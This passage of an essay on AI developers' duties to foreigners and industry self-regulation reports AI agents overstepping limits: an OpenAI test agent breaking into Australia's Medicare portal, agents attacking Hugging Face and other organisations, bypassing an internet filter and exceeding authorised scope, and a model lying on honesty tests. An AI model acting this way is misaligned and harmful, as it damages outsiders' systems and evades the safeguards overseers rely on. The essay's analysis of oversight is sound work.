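Under the principles, a company should publish a human rights policy, carry out due diligence, and help to remedy any harm it causes. Due diligence means looking for ways its work harms or might harm people, acting on what it finds, checking whether that worked, and reporting the results. A developer about to give an agent internet access could work out whose systems the agent might reach, block the dangerous routes, and check the logs to see whether the blocks worked. A company that can't do everything at once should start with the harms that are most serious, most widespread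 or hardest to reverse.

What a company owes after harm occurs depends on its part in it. If an AI agent attacks somebody during a developer's own test, the developer has caused the harm and should help put it right. If a criminal misuses a released model, the developer also owes a remedy if it contributed by leaving out reasonable safeguards. If it did not contribute, it needn't pay for the damage, but it should still use its influence over its customers to prevent further harm.

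The principles create no new obligations in international law, and nobody can sue a company for ignoring them. Countries have been negotiating a binding treaty since 2014 without agreeing on one. A few have put parts of the principles into national law, as France did in 2017 for its largest companies.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has similar Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which it revised in 2023 to cover due diligence on technology. They are also voluntary, but each participating government has to run an office that hears complaints. The office can offer mediation and publish its conclusions, but it can't order a company to do anything. The United States and Australia take part, but China does not.

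Both organisations have since applied their standards to AI. In 2025, the UN's working group on business and human rights published a report aimed mainly at governments and companies that buy or use AI systems. The OECD followed in 2026 with due diligence guidance that also covers developers.

The philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh argues for a similar duty without relying on either organisation. In *Does Global Business Have a Responsibility to Promote Just Institutions?* (2009), he argues that the ordinary duty not to harm people requires multinationals to help build decent institutions in countries that lack them. At home, a firm can rely on inspectors, courts and newspapers to catch some of the harm it fails to notice. Where those are missing, the same conduct is more dangerous, so the firm has to supply the protection itself, help others supply it, or stay away.

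Hsieh is nevertheless sceptical of the UN's language. In *Should Business Have Human Rights Obligations?* (2015), he argues against giving firms human rights obligations, because human rights mainly concern the duty of political institutions to treat people as equals, and companies are not governments. On his view, a developer that carelessly releases an agent that harms a foreign hospital has still done wrong, but it has breached the ordinary duty not to harm others through carelessness rather than a human rights obligation.

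### Why one country's law protects foreigners too little

Between the two world wars, a smelter at Trail in British Columbia sent sulphur fumes over farms in the US state of Washington. Washington's courts had no jurisdiction over the Canadian company, and Canadian courts traditionally wouldn't hear claims about damage to foreign land. The farmers had to rely on the US government, which got Canada to accept arbitration. The tribunal awarded $78,000 in 1938. In 1941, it ordered controls on the smelter and held that no state may let fumes from its territory do serious damage in another. The controls took more than a decade to get, and were possible only because two friendly governments agreed to be bound by the tribunal's decision.

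A government that regulates its own companies may also leave foreigners out of its calculations. Suppose a precaution costs an American developer $60 million and prevents $200 million of expected harm around the world. If a quarter of that harm would fall on Americans, a regulator who counted only them would see $50 million of benefits and reject a rule requiring the precaution. Under White House guidance from 2003, US agencies focus on costs and benefits to citizens and residents, and report effects abroad separately. President Biden replaced that guidance in 2023, and President Trump restored it in 2025.

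A government's estimate of harm can depend heavily on whether it counts harm abroad. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2020 that federal estimates of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide had become about seven times smaller once officials counted only domestic damage. An AI developer therefore can't treat its government's refusal to regulate as a judgment that the danger to foreigners is acceptable, since officials may never have considered that danger.

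Foreign victims can sue in the company's own country, but the courts there may decline to hear the case. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A US judge sent the victims' claims against the plant's American parent, Union Carbide, to the Indian courts. In 1989, the company settled them for $470 million, about a seventh of the $3.3 billion the Indian government had sought. Victims who win in their own country's courts may still have to collect from a company whose assets are abroad. US state courts often enforce a foreign award of damages, but they generally won't enforce a foreign fine.

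Governments also compete for the industry. Australia is trying to attract AI companies to train their models there, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It has still refused to loosen its copyright law for developers, and it hopes that local training will give its officials more "access and influence". A country that hosts data centres can inspect them, but it risks driving companies away if it inspects too strictly.

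### The breach of the Medicare portal

In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research Australian public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of messages that a minister released in November. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

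The agent found that it could run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It retrieved both public and unpublished data. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the unpublished material included aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the portal held no individual medical or financial records. Three other government systems may also have been affected, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

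| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email |
| September 15 | They confirm that the server has a flaw |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

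The 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident are easier to defend than the 29 days that followed. The company was reviewing billions of test and training runs, so even a reasonable search might have missed this one for a while. (It could perhaps have prevented the breach by keeping an agent without the usual safeguards off the open internet.) Once OpenAI knew, it said it was waiting because it was "validating and investigating the facts".

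That reason justifies delaying a full report, but not a warning. The server still had the flaw, and anyone else who found it could have used it. OpenAI could have written on the first day that one of its models had apparently run commands through the reporting page and that the company was still checking the details.

OpenAI emailed its warning to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. An outside researcher who had spotted the flaw could reasonably have written there, but OpenAI's own agent had used the flaw to break in. Services Australia took about 36 hours to notice the email, and it had not detected the intrusion itself. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese saying that the government would investigate that failure too. The agency's poor detection made OpenAI's warning more important, since Australia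 might otherwise never have learned of the breach.

OpenAI apologised on September 29 (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026). On October 6, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and said, "We are sorry and we know we have work to do" (Dynamic Business, *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*). He accepted that the company should have told the government sooner and promised to report incidents immediately. The company admitted that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). Kwon also described new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

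OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that notifying Australia was currently up to them, and both said they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The companies themselves thus described an enforcement gap. OpenAI still owed the agency a prompt email, although it had no clear legal duty to send even the late one.

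The UN principles do not apply easily to this case. Nobody has shown that the agent violated anyone's human rights, since it apparently read no personal information. Medicare holds data on more than 27 million people (VicNews, *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?*, 2026), so due diligence should have considered the danger to their privacy. But the actual harm was that the agency lost control of its server and had to investigate and repair it. Heath's argument covers this harm directly, because OpenAI's test imposed it on people who were not party to the test.

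### What Australia could do about it

Before the breach, Australia had planned to handle AI mostly with existing laws. In its response to a Senate inquiry on AI, the Australian Government said established laws would "remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks". Those laws make it a crime to break into a computer, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken them. But someone commits the basic federal offence only if they intend the access and know it is unauthorised, and OpenAI says its model took actions the company did not intend.

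No court has tested that defence. The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation, although Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) had reported calls for a prosecution. Albanese didn't directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law. So OpenAI's location in the United States isn't the whole reason nobody has punished it, since the police never reached the point of needing American help.

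A civil suit would also have limits. Australia could seek the cost of investigating and repairing the portal, but Albanese called the direct consequences "minor". If a $2 million precaution would have prevented $200,000 of damage in this case and a 1% chance of $500 million of damage elsewhere, it would have been worth taking, because the expected harm was $5.2 million. But OpenAI would owe only $200,000 in this case, a tenth of what the precaution would have cost.

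On November 10, the government published 18 recommendations from an urgent review and accepted all of them. It did not publish the review itself. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) sets out the main ones:

- The government should consider making developers report safety incidents within a fixed time.
- It should look for ways to encourage early reports, including reports of near misses, for instance by limiting how officials can use what a company tells them.
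- It should consider a "failure to prevent" offence, for a company whose model does harm that the company took no reasonable steps to prevent.

Under the last proposal, prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone at the company intended the agent to break in, only that the company had been careless. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

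The government also plans a regulator that can impose significant penalties. Developers would have to secure their models during both development and use, allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly. None of this is law yet, and the government intends to introduce its bill in 2027. Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026) points out that accepting the recommendations creates no new offence, and describes the plan as aimed at companies that want to operate advanced AI in Australia. If the law covers only those companies, a developer that sells nothing in Australia could harm Australians from abroad without having to obey it.

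### Where governments can already reach

Fewer governments would have to act to close the international gap in AI regulation than to close the one for greenhouse gases, which every country emits, because companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models. If both governments required their developers to contain AI agents during tests, the rules would protect people in nearly every other country too. As with European exports of banned pesticides, the governments that could act are known, and the main obstacle is getting them to use their powers.

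Countries without leading developers can regulate foreign ones by setting conditions for access to their markets. The EU AI Act covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, and requires non-EU providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. A developer may find it easier to take the same precautions everywhere than to build a separate model for Europe, in which case the European rule would also protect people elsewhere, such as Australians. But companies can also withhold their models. In 2024, Meta said it would not release some of its Llama models in Europe because it considered the rules too unpredictable.

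A country with a smaller market has less leverage over a foreign developer. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $40 billion, of which 1.5%, or $600 million, comes from Australia. If a third of that $600 million is profit, the developer would rather pay up to $200 million a year for precautions than leave. A secure test environment would cost much less than that, but Australia probably couldn't impose a long delay on the developer's next model. Australia might also face pressure from the developer's home government. Cyprus Mail notes that Washington has criticised Australia's ban on social media for children under 16.

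A law based on market access also works best for released products. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was not a product, and OpenAI could have run the same test without any Australian customers. Its Australian customers do give the country some influence over OpenAI, but that is partly luck.

Governments could also influence developers through the supply of chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used to train advanced models, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The few governments that control this supply could allow sales only to developers that accept inspections. So far, the United States has mainly used its export controls to keep advanced chips from China. These controls affect which country has the most computing power, but they don't make developers that get the chips more careful.

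All this weakens the claim that nobody *can* regulate a developer across borders, but the developer's duty stands in the meantime.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On September 25, 2026, after a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. China's statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

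A channel for incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it was not a deliberate attack. But the announcement sets no limit on what developers may train or release, and provides for no inspections or penalties. The governments can also share only what they know. OpenAI took nearly two months to find the Medicare breach in its own records, and a hotline between governments would not have revealed it sooner. Australia isn't part of the dialogue either.

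A wider agreement does not seem close. Dynamic Business reports that Australia joined more than 20 countries in calling for AI to remain under human direction and control, but that the United States and China have not signed up.

### Would restraint hand the lead to a rival state?

Some people argue that a developer can harm foreigners by being too careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligent AI to give the first state that had it a decisive military advantage, and feared how an authoritarian government would use it. He also argued that a comfortable American lead would make AI safer, because the United States could then slow down at the dangerous moment, which it couldn't do in a close race.

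Someone making the strongest version of the argument would accept everything Heath says about outsiders. They would agree that the American developer's work endangers Australians and Nigerians, and that these people's interests count. On this view, however, Australians and Nigerians would be in more danger if a Chinese developer got there first, because its AI would be no safer and the Chinese government would use it to coerce them. A precaution that made the American developer lose its lead would therefore leave the people it was meant to protect worse off.

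Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of a disaster by *a*, and the disaster would cost the world *D*. Suppose it also raises the chance that the rival state leads by *b*, and that a rival's lead would be worse for the world by *W*. The precaution does more good than harm if

*aD > bW*

Let *D* be $10 trillion and *W* be $20 trillion. The table compares a week spent securing a test environment with a year's pause, using invented probabilities.

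| | Fall in the chance of a disaster | Harm prevented | Rise in the chance that the rival leads | Harm caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week on a secure test environment | 0.01 points | $1 billion | 0.001 points | $200 million |
| One year's pause | 1 point | $100 billion | 10 points | $2 trillion |

On these numbers, the argument succeeds against the pause but not against the secure test environment. The pause would be worthwhile only if a disaster would cost more than $200 trillion, well over a year of world output. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone would put the cost far higher, and would reject the argument even against a long pause.

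The argument rests on several assumptions that its defenders don't always state. One is that the precaution would use up the lead. If an American developer is a year ahead, it can spend a month on testing and still be 11 months ahead. Another is that the rival won't slow down in response. If Beijing is rushing mainly because it fears an American lead, American restraint might lower the danger on both sides. Chinese developers can make the same argument about America, and each side can then cite the other's haste as evidence. The dialogue and the incident channel have some value here because they give each government an easy way to find out whether the other would accept a limit.

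The argument also depends on treating the rival's victory as a loss to the world. If *W* consists mostly of profits and influence that would go to China instead of the United States, most of it is a transfer between countries, like the customers a factory loses to its competitor. A Nigerian has little reason to accept a higher risk of disaster to prevent that transfer. The fear of coercion is a better reason, because the victims would include third countries. But people in those countries, whom nobody has consulted, may judge the two powers differently from an executive in San Francisco.

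Even where the assumptions hold, it isn't obvious that a company should be the one to act on them. A developer that releases a dangerous model to keep its country ahead is setting national strategy, which Friedman would have called the work of elected officials. If the government thinks the race is worth the risk, it can say so and take responsibility for the people it exposes to that risk.

Finally, many precautions would help the leading country stay ahead. Aschenbrenner himself complained that American laboratories guarded their secrets so poorly that China could steal them, and a stolen model would close the gap faster than any pause. OpenAI could also have met its duties to Australia without helping China, by running its test behind a barrier and sending Services Australia a short email in August.

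## What would the duty require, and do firms meet it unforced?

The case for the factory's filter suggests that frontier developers should do what a well-designed, enforceable law would require. A developer should imagine legislators who know everything its own staff know and can enforce the law for free, since the expense of inspectors doesn't excuse the firm. These legislators would require a precaution only if it prevented more harm than it cost. The developer need not take measures that help only once every firm takes them, just as driving on the right in Sweden made sense only once everyone switched.

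### Reports, tests and internal models

These legislators would make developers report more incidents than SB 53 does. RubyGems and Services Australia could both have repaired a flaw sooner if someone had warned them, and a regulator that hears about many small escapes may notice a pattern before a large one happens. Reporting would also cost little. If writing up each of the 80-odd losses of control that OpenAI described to California took $20,000 of staff time, the total would be $1.6 million. But requiring a report on every request that a barrier blocks would be excessive, because an agent may try a forbidden address thousands of times a night and fail, and the serious incidents would be hard to find among so many reports. It seems enough to report at once when an agent enters somebody else's system or deceives the people monitoring it, and to send a quarterly count of the rest.

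Containing a model raises the cost of testing it, because a sealed environment takes time to build, and it also makes some tasks less realistic. Suppose one test in a hundred ends with an agent escaping and doing $50 million of damage, so the expected harm is $500,000 per test. A monitoring system that stops nine escapes in ten prevents $450,000 of that harm, so the developer should buy it if it costs $100,000 per test. A second system that stops nine in ten of the remaining escapes prevents only another $45,000, so it isn't worth buying at the same price. But if a more capable model could do $500 million of damage, the second system would prevent $450,000 of expected harm per test, and the developer should buy that too.

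Models that a developer uses only internally need as much care as the ones it sells. A model's danger to outsiders depends on what it can do and what it can reach, not on whether it is sold. Ball would have regulators oversee the whole company, including its internal models, partly because developers now update their models almost weekly. The main drawback is delay. If a new model would save each of 2,000 engineers $5,000 of work a month, assessing it for a month before anyone used it would cost $10 million. The developer could recover some of that by allowing the model to do work that needs no internet access during the assessment. Copying every safeguard from the public version would be excessive, though. A filter that blocks customers' requests for malware would also stop the company's security team from testing whether the model can write it.

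### Victims, staff and lawmakers

A developer whose agent has broken into someone's server owes a prompt warning, as the Medicare breach showed. An efficient law might well make it pay compensation too. This is more contested, since efficiency seems to require only the right amount of care, but strict liability also limits how much risky activity firms take on. If the developer's own logs show that its agent did the damage, it should cover the investigation and repairs without making the victim prove fault. It needn't compensate everyone harmed indirectly, such as an investor in a company whose product launch slipped because a supplier was repairing its server. No developer could compensate the victims of a pandemic, so a promise to pay can't replace precautions against one.

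A better law than SB 53 would protect staff in any job who report a danger, and a developer can promise them that protection now. The developer would have to investigate some false alarms and might lose a few commercial secrets. The promise should not cover publishing a model's weights, customers' data or working attack code, because staff can describe what went wrong to a regulator or an evaluator without publishing any of these.

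Heath's rule against opposing corrective regulation can also demand too much. Taken literally, it might require developers to stay silent about a badly drafted bill, although legislators need their knowledge. The rule should allow a firm to object if it offers another way to give outsiders the same protection. For example, a firm that asks for 30 days to report an incident instead of 15 has still accepted a duty to report, unlike one that pays for advertisements against any deadline. A developer may therefore have to accept a rule that it could have defeated. It also shouldn't support needlessly expensive rules to keep out smaller rivals, because that would break Heath's rule against barriers to entry.

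Firms can block a law by offering a voluntary programme instead. American power companies opposed government rules on coal ash, a toxic residue of burning coal, and followed their industry group's voluntary plan for handling it. The Environmental Protection Agency then stepped back from regulating it. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

### Becoming checkable

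A developer could do all this in private and ask the public to trust it. Someone might defend the secrecy by arguing that inspection is only a means, so a company that really takes every precaution harms nobody by refusing inspectors.

One problem is that the company can't be sure it has taken every precaution. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's scaling policy, says in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But people under that pressure are poor judges of whether they have given in to it.

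Secrecy also helps careless firms. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox describe how a shared code of conduct can act as a "smoke screen" if outsiders can't tell which members follow it. Careless members gain the reputation of careful ones without making the effort. A careful developer that refuses inspection makes it easier for a careless one to refuse too, and its rivals can't safely match restraint they can't see. Anyone who bases the duty on rights can add that strangers whom a company endangers are entitled to more than the company's own word, because the company profits from being believed.

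If outsiders can't check whether a firm is meeting its duty, the firm has a further duty to let them. It should keep records, state its promises precisely enough to be tested, and admit evaluators who can publish what they find. The rule for deciding when to search for faults also limits this duty. Suppose a team of evaluators costs $20 million a year and has a 10% chance of finding a fault that the staff had missed. The fault would do $1 billion of expected harm and cost $50 million to fix, so finding it would save $950 million. The team is therefore worth 10% of that, or $95 million. A second team with only a 1% chance of finding another such fault would be worth $9.5 million, less than its $20 million cost.

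Evaluators don't need to see everything, and each additional person with access to a model's weights gives a thief another target. The public needs to see even less. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. This is a reasonable compromise if the company can't choose which conclusions the evaluators publish.

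### Chemical plants that policed themselves

Firms seldom act from a single motive, so it is hard to measure whether they do such things unforced. A fair standard is to count an act as unforced if no law required it and the firm wasn't trying to limit the damage from public exposure, an investigation or a threatened rule. By that standard, some of the best-known voluntary programmes were always at least partly forced.

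The American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care in 1989. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% over the previous decade. During that decade, the Bhopal disaster had hurt even companies that had nothing to do with it. Members had to adopt a code of more than 100 management practices, but each set its own targets and assessed its own progress. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the code.

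King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They used the emissions that American factories must report to the government, weighting 246 chemicals by toxicity. For each year, they compared each plant's reported emissions with an estimate of what a plant of its size, in its branch of the industry, would normally emit. They then compared the progress of Responsible Care's members (130 in 1990 and 160 in 1996) with that of other firms.

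Dirtier firms were more likely to belong to the programme, and its members improved more slowly than non-members. Membership no longer had a statistically significant effect on improvement when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it is weak evidence either way. The study gives good reason to doubt that the programme made its members cleaner, but not to conclude that it made them dirtier.

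The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members kept improving at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it.

In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) explains why this kind of programme is fragile. When an industry fails to regulate itself, the harm often falls on all its firms, so each is tempted to leave the effort to others. Responsible Care later added outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report found that his research with Lenox helped the programme improve. He thinks effective programmes usually have impartial checks, and that campaign groups or the threat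 of regulation make their members comply.

### Reactors and pulp mills

The nuclear industry's experience supports King. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Around 2010, it inspected 66 sites with 104 reactors, visiting each site every two years. Its teams of about 20 included engineers on loan from other operators. INPO graded each site from 1 to 5 and read out the grades at a private meeting of all 26 operators' chief executives. An executive whose site received a 4 had to explain the grade to the others on the spot. INPO's budget was $99 million, or a little under $1 million per reactor.

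Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, credits this system with transforming safety at American reactors. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer after the 1980s, though government inspectors and insurers contributed to the decline along with INPO.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) found that INPO had no legal authority over the operators. Its influence came partly from the government's power over them. In the 1980s, INPO complained repeatedly about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where inspectors had found staff asleep on the job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down, a panel that INPO had convened condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. Top grades from INPO also lowered operators' insurance premiums. King and Lenox add that regulation limited competition between operators, so a careful operator was less likely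 to lose business. AI developers compete fiercely, and no American agency has similar authority over them.

Some firms go beyond the law. Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003), in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, studied 14 pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia and the US states of Washington and Georgia. They interviewed managers and, where they could, regulators and activists, and collected water pollution data from 1998 and 1999. The mills generally obeyed their permits, and most had gone beyond them in several ways. Their emissions of organic waste and suspended solids were generally well below the legal limits.

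Regulation had driven most of the improvement over the previous decades, but it didn't explain the differences that remained. The three mills that released the least organic waste emitted 23% as much as the three that released the most, and cleaner and dirtier mills often operated under the same law. One of the cleaner mills stood on a city's waterfront, in view of office workers and several environmental groups, and its manager met members of those groups two or three times a month. One of the dirtiest mills was the main employer in a small town in the same state. Managers talked about needing a "social licence" as well as a legal one.

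Kagan and colleagues also rated each mill's management on a five-step scale from "environmental laggards" to "true believers". The correlation between commitment and low organic pollution was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is limited evidence that conscience matters, because it comes from only about a dozen mills. The researchers also judged commitment partly by what managers had done about pollution, so the two measures may overlap. And the more committed mills tended to belong to corporations that had been more profitable a few years earlier.

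No mill, even among the true believers, had built a closed system that discharged nothing, and one that tried to stop using chlorine altogether lost too much money and gave up. The title of a later study of trucking companies, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham's *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (2009), indicates that social pressure doesn't reach every industry.

Like the waterfront mill, a frontier developer is famous, and journalists watch it closely. But outsiders can't see what its AI agents do the way the mill's neighbours could see foam when a pipe burst, which gives the developer another reason to let someone inspect the agents' activity.

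### Scoring AI companies' promises

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect unreleased weights and report publicly on safety. They made these promises under some pressure, because the government had asked for them and was considering regulation.

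Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For each question, they gave a company a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 answers, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

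The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. On protecting model weights, eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9% in one place, but the companies' individual scores add up to the lower figure.)

A zero means that the company hadn't published sufficient evidence, so some of these companies may have had good security that they didn't describe. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but mainly because many of the companies made no such products and received the points automatically. The study therefore measures disclosure better than conduct, and can't show whether the promise changed what a company did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish what they have done within six months of making a commitment, and say whether they changed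 anything because of it. The 17% for weight security is still a serious failure to publish enough for outsiders to check, since a company can reveal that it has a programme against insider theft without telling thieves how to get around it.

More recent evidence concerns the companies' own safety frameworks. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, describes several cases:

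- In August 2025, xAI said it wouldn't release a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.
- In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model with its "high" rating for cyber capability. Gallagher says this should have triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it had no robust way to measure.
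- The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning system, which then scored 84.6% on a difficult test. Gemini 3 Pro, the older model that Google said Deep Think ran on, had scored 31.1%. Asked about new risk evaluations, Google pointed to those of Gemini 3 Pro, and said later that it had done additional ones.

A campaign group chose these cases, so they don't show how often companies keep their promises. Google may well have tested the update properly. But in each case the company decided what its own rule meant, and nobody else could overrule it before the release. OpenAI's defence is the most troubling because, if a safeguard applies only after a company detects a certain ability, the company can avoid the safeguard by not learning how to measure that ability.

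### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its own work, which sceptics had thought developers were unlikely to do. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company had paused training aimed at its next products for two weeks, a pause it announced on August 18. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned training run until August 28. No law required this, and two weeks matter in a close race. But OpenAI acted after its agents' attack on Hugging Face had become public, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. A self-interested company might have paused for that long just to repair a security flaw that threatened its business.

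Anthropic's pause followed its own disclosure. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, it said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the breaches itself, though OpenAI's admission had made people more likely to ask about such incidents. Its pause was closer to unforced than OpenAI's, but it also came after outsiders had been harmed.

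OpenAI stopped much more in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that it would pause training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models. The company said it did so because an agent had bypassed an internet filter on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. That incident seems to have hurt nobody, so pausing for that reason alone would have shown impressive restraint. But by September 25, when OpenAI announced the pause, people also knew that its agents had probed American government websites, and Australia's prime minister had revealed the Medicare breach the day before. Associated Press linked the pause to the American incidents. The evidence doesn't show which reason mattered most.

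OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest candidate for unforced restraint. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had dropped a public release planned for October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. The company found the problem in its own tests, when outsiders couldn't have known about it, and gave up revenue by acting on it. But it also had other motives. The Federal Trade Commission had been investigating AI developers for weeks, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), and businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. The decision also leaves open how OpenAI may use the model internally, and internal use was what had injured outsiders that summer.

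In all four cases, the developer stopped after its own models had misbehaved, so none shows a company giving up something valuable because of a danger that had not yet appeared. But each company stayed at the front of the industry after pausing, which is evidence against the claim that even a short pause is commercial suicide.

### What became of the promise to admit evaluators

In his September essay, Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check training as well as finished models and report incidents. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that he did so after researchers had left Anthropic and warned publicly about the technology. The company also had its own breaches to answer for. But nobody had demanded this particular step, and the White House accord on outside auditors came more than two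 weeks later.

Anthropic has largely kept the promise. On October 15, it announced that it had begun giving a METR team this access. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees would see nearly everything the company's own risk team sees, except for user data, legal matters and the design of the models. METR will publish its analysis. Anthropic can ask it to black out information in categories fixed in advance, but can't forbid publication.

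In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), written before these terms appeared, SE Gyges argued that METR couldn't restrain Anthropic because it was too small, its staff had close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. The terms address some of these objections. METR can publish a damaging conclusion, and people would notice if Anthropic ended its access. But six people can't read everything that thousands of agents do. King and Lenox thought that self-regulation might need sanctions imposed by "informed outsiders". METR is now well informed, but its only sanction is publicity, since it can't stop a release or fine anyone.

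Anthropic has also engaged Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture, a consulting firm, announced a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, so its independence is harder to defend than METR's.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October, it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them said they believed the company had fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell who is right. If the two employees are right, OpenAI punished the openness it had promised. Even if OpenAI is right, it needs to tell the remaining staff clearly what they may discuss with evaluators,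 because frightened employees will say too little.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. He also says that no one was forcing OpenAI. No law required the agreements, but the company had signed the accord and was under investigation. California sued it the same day, but the lawsuit can't explain the agreements, because OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising the contracts.

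Both companies have therefore taken real steps on the promise within three months, which is better than most of the record. CNBC reports that nobody has settled how to fund evaluators in the long run or how much access to give them. A company that pays its evaluators and can end their contracts has leverage over them that INPO's members didn't have over INPO.

### What developers asked of lawmakers

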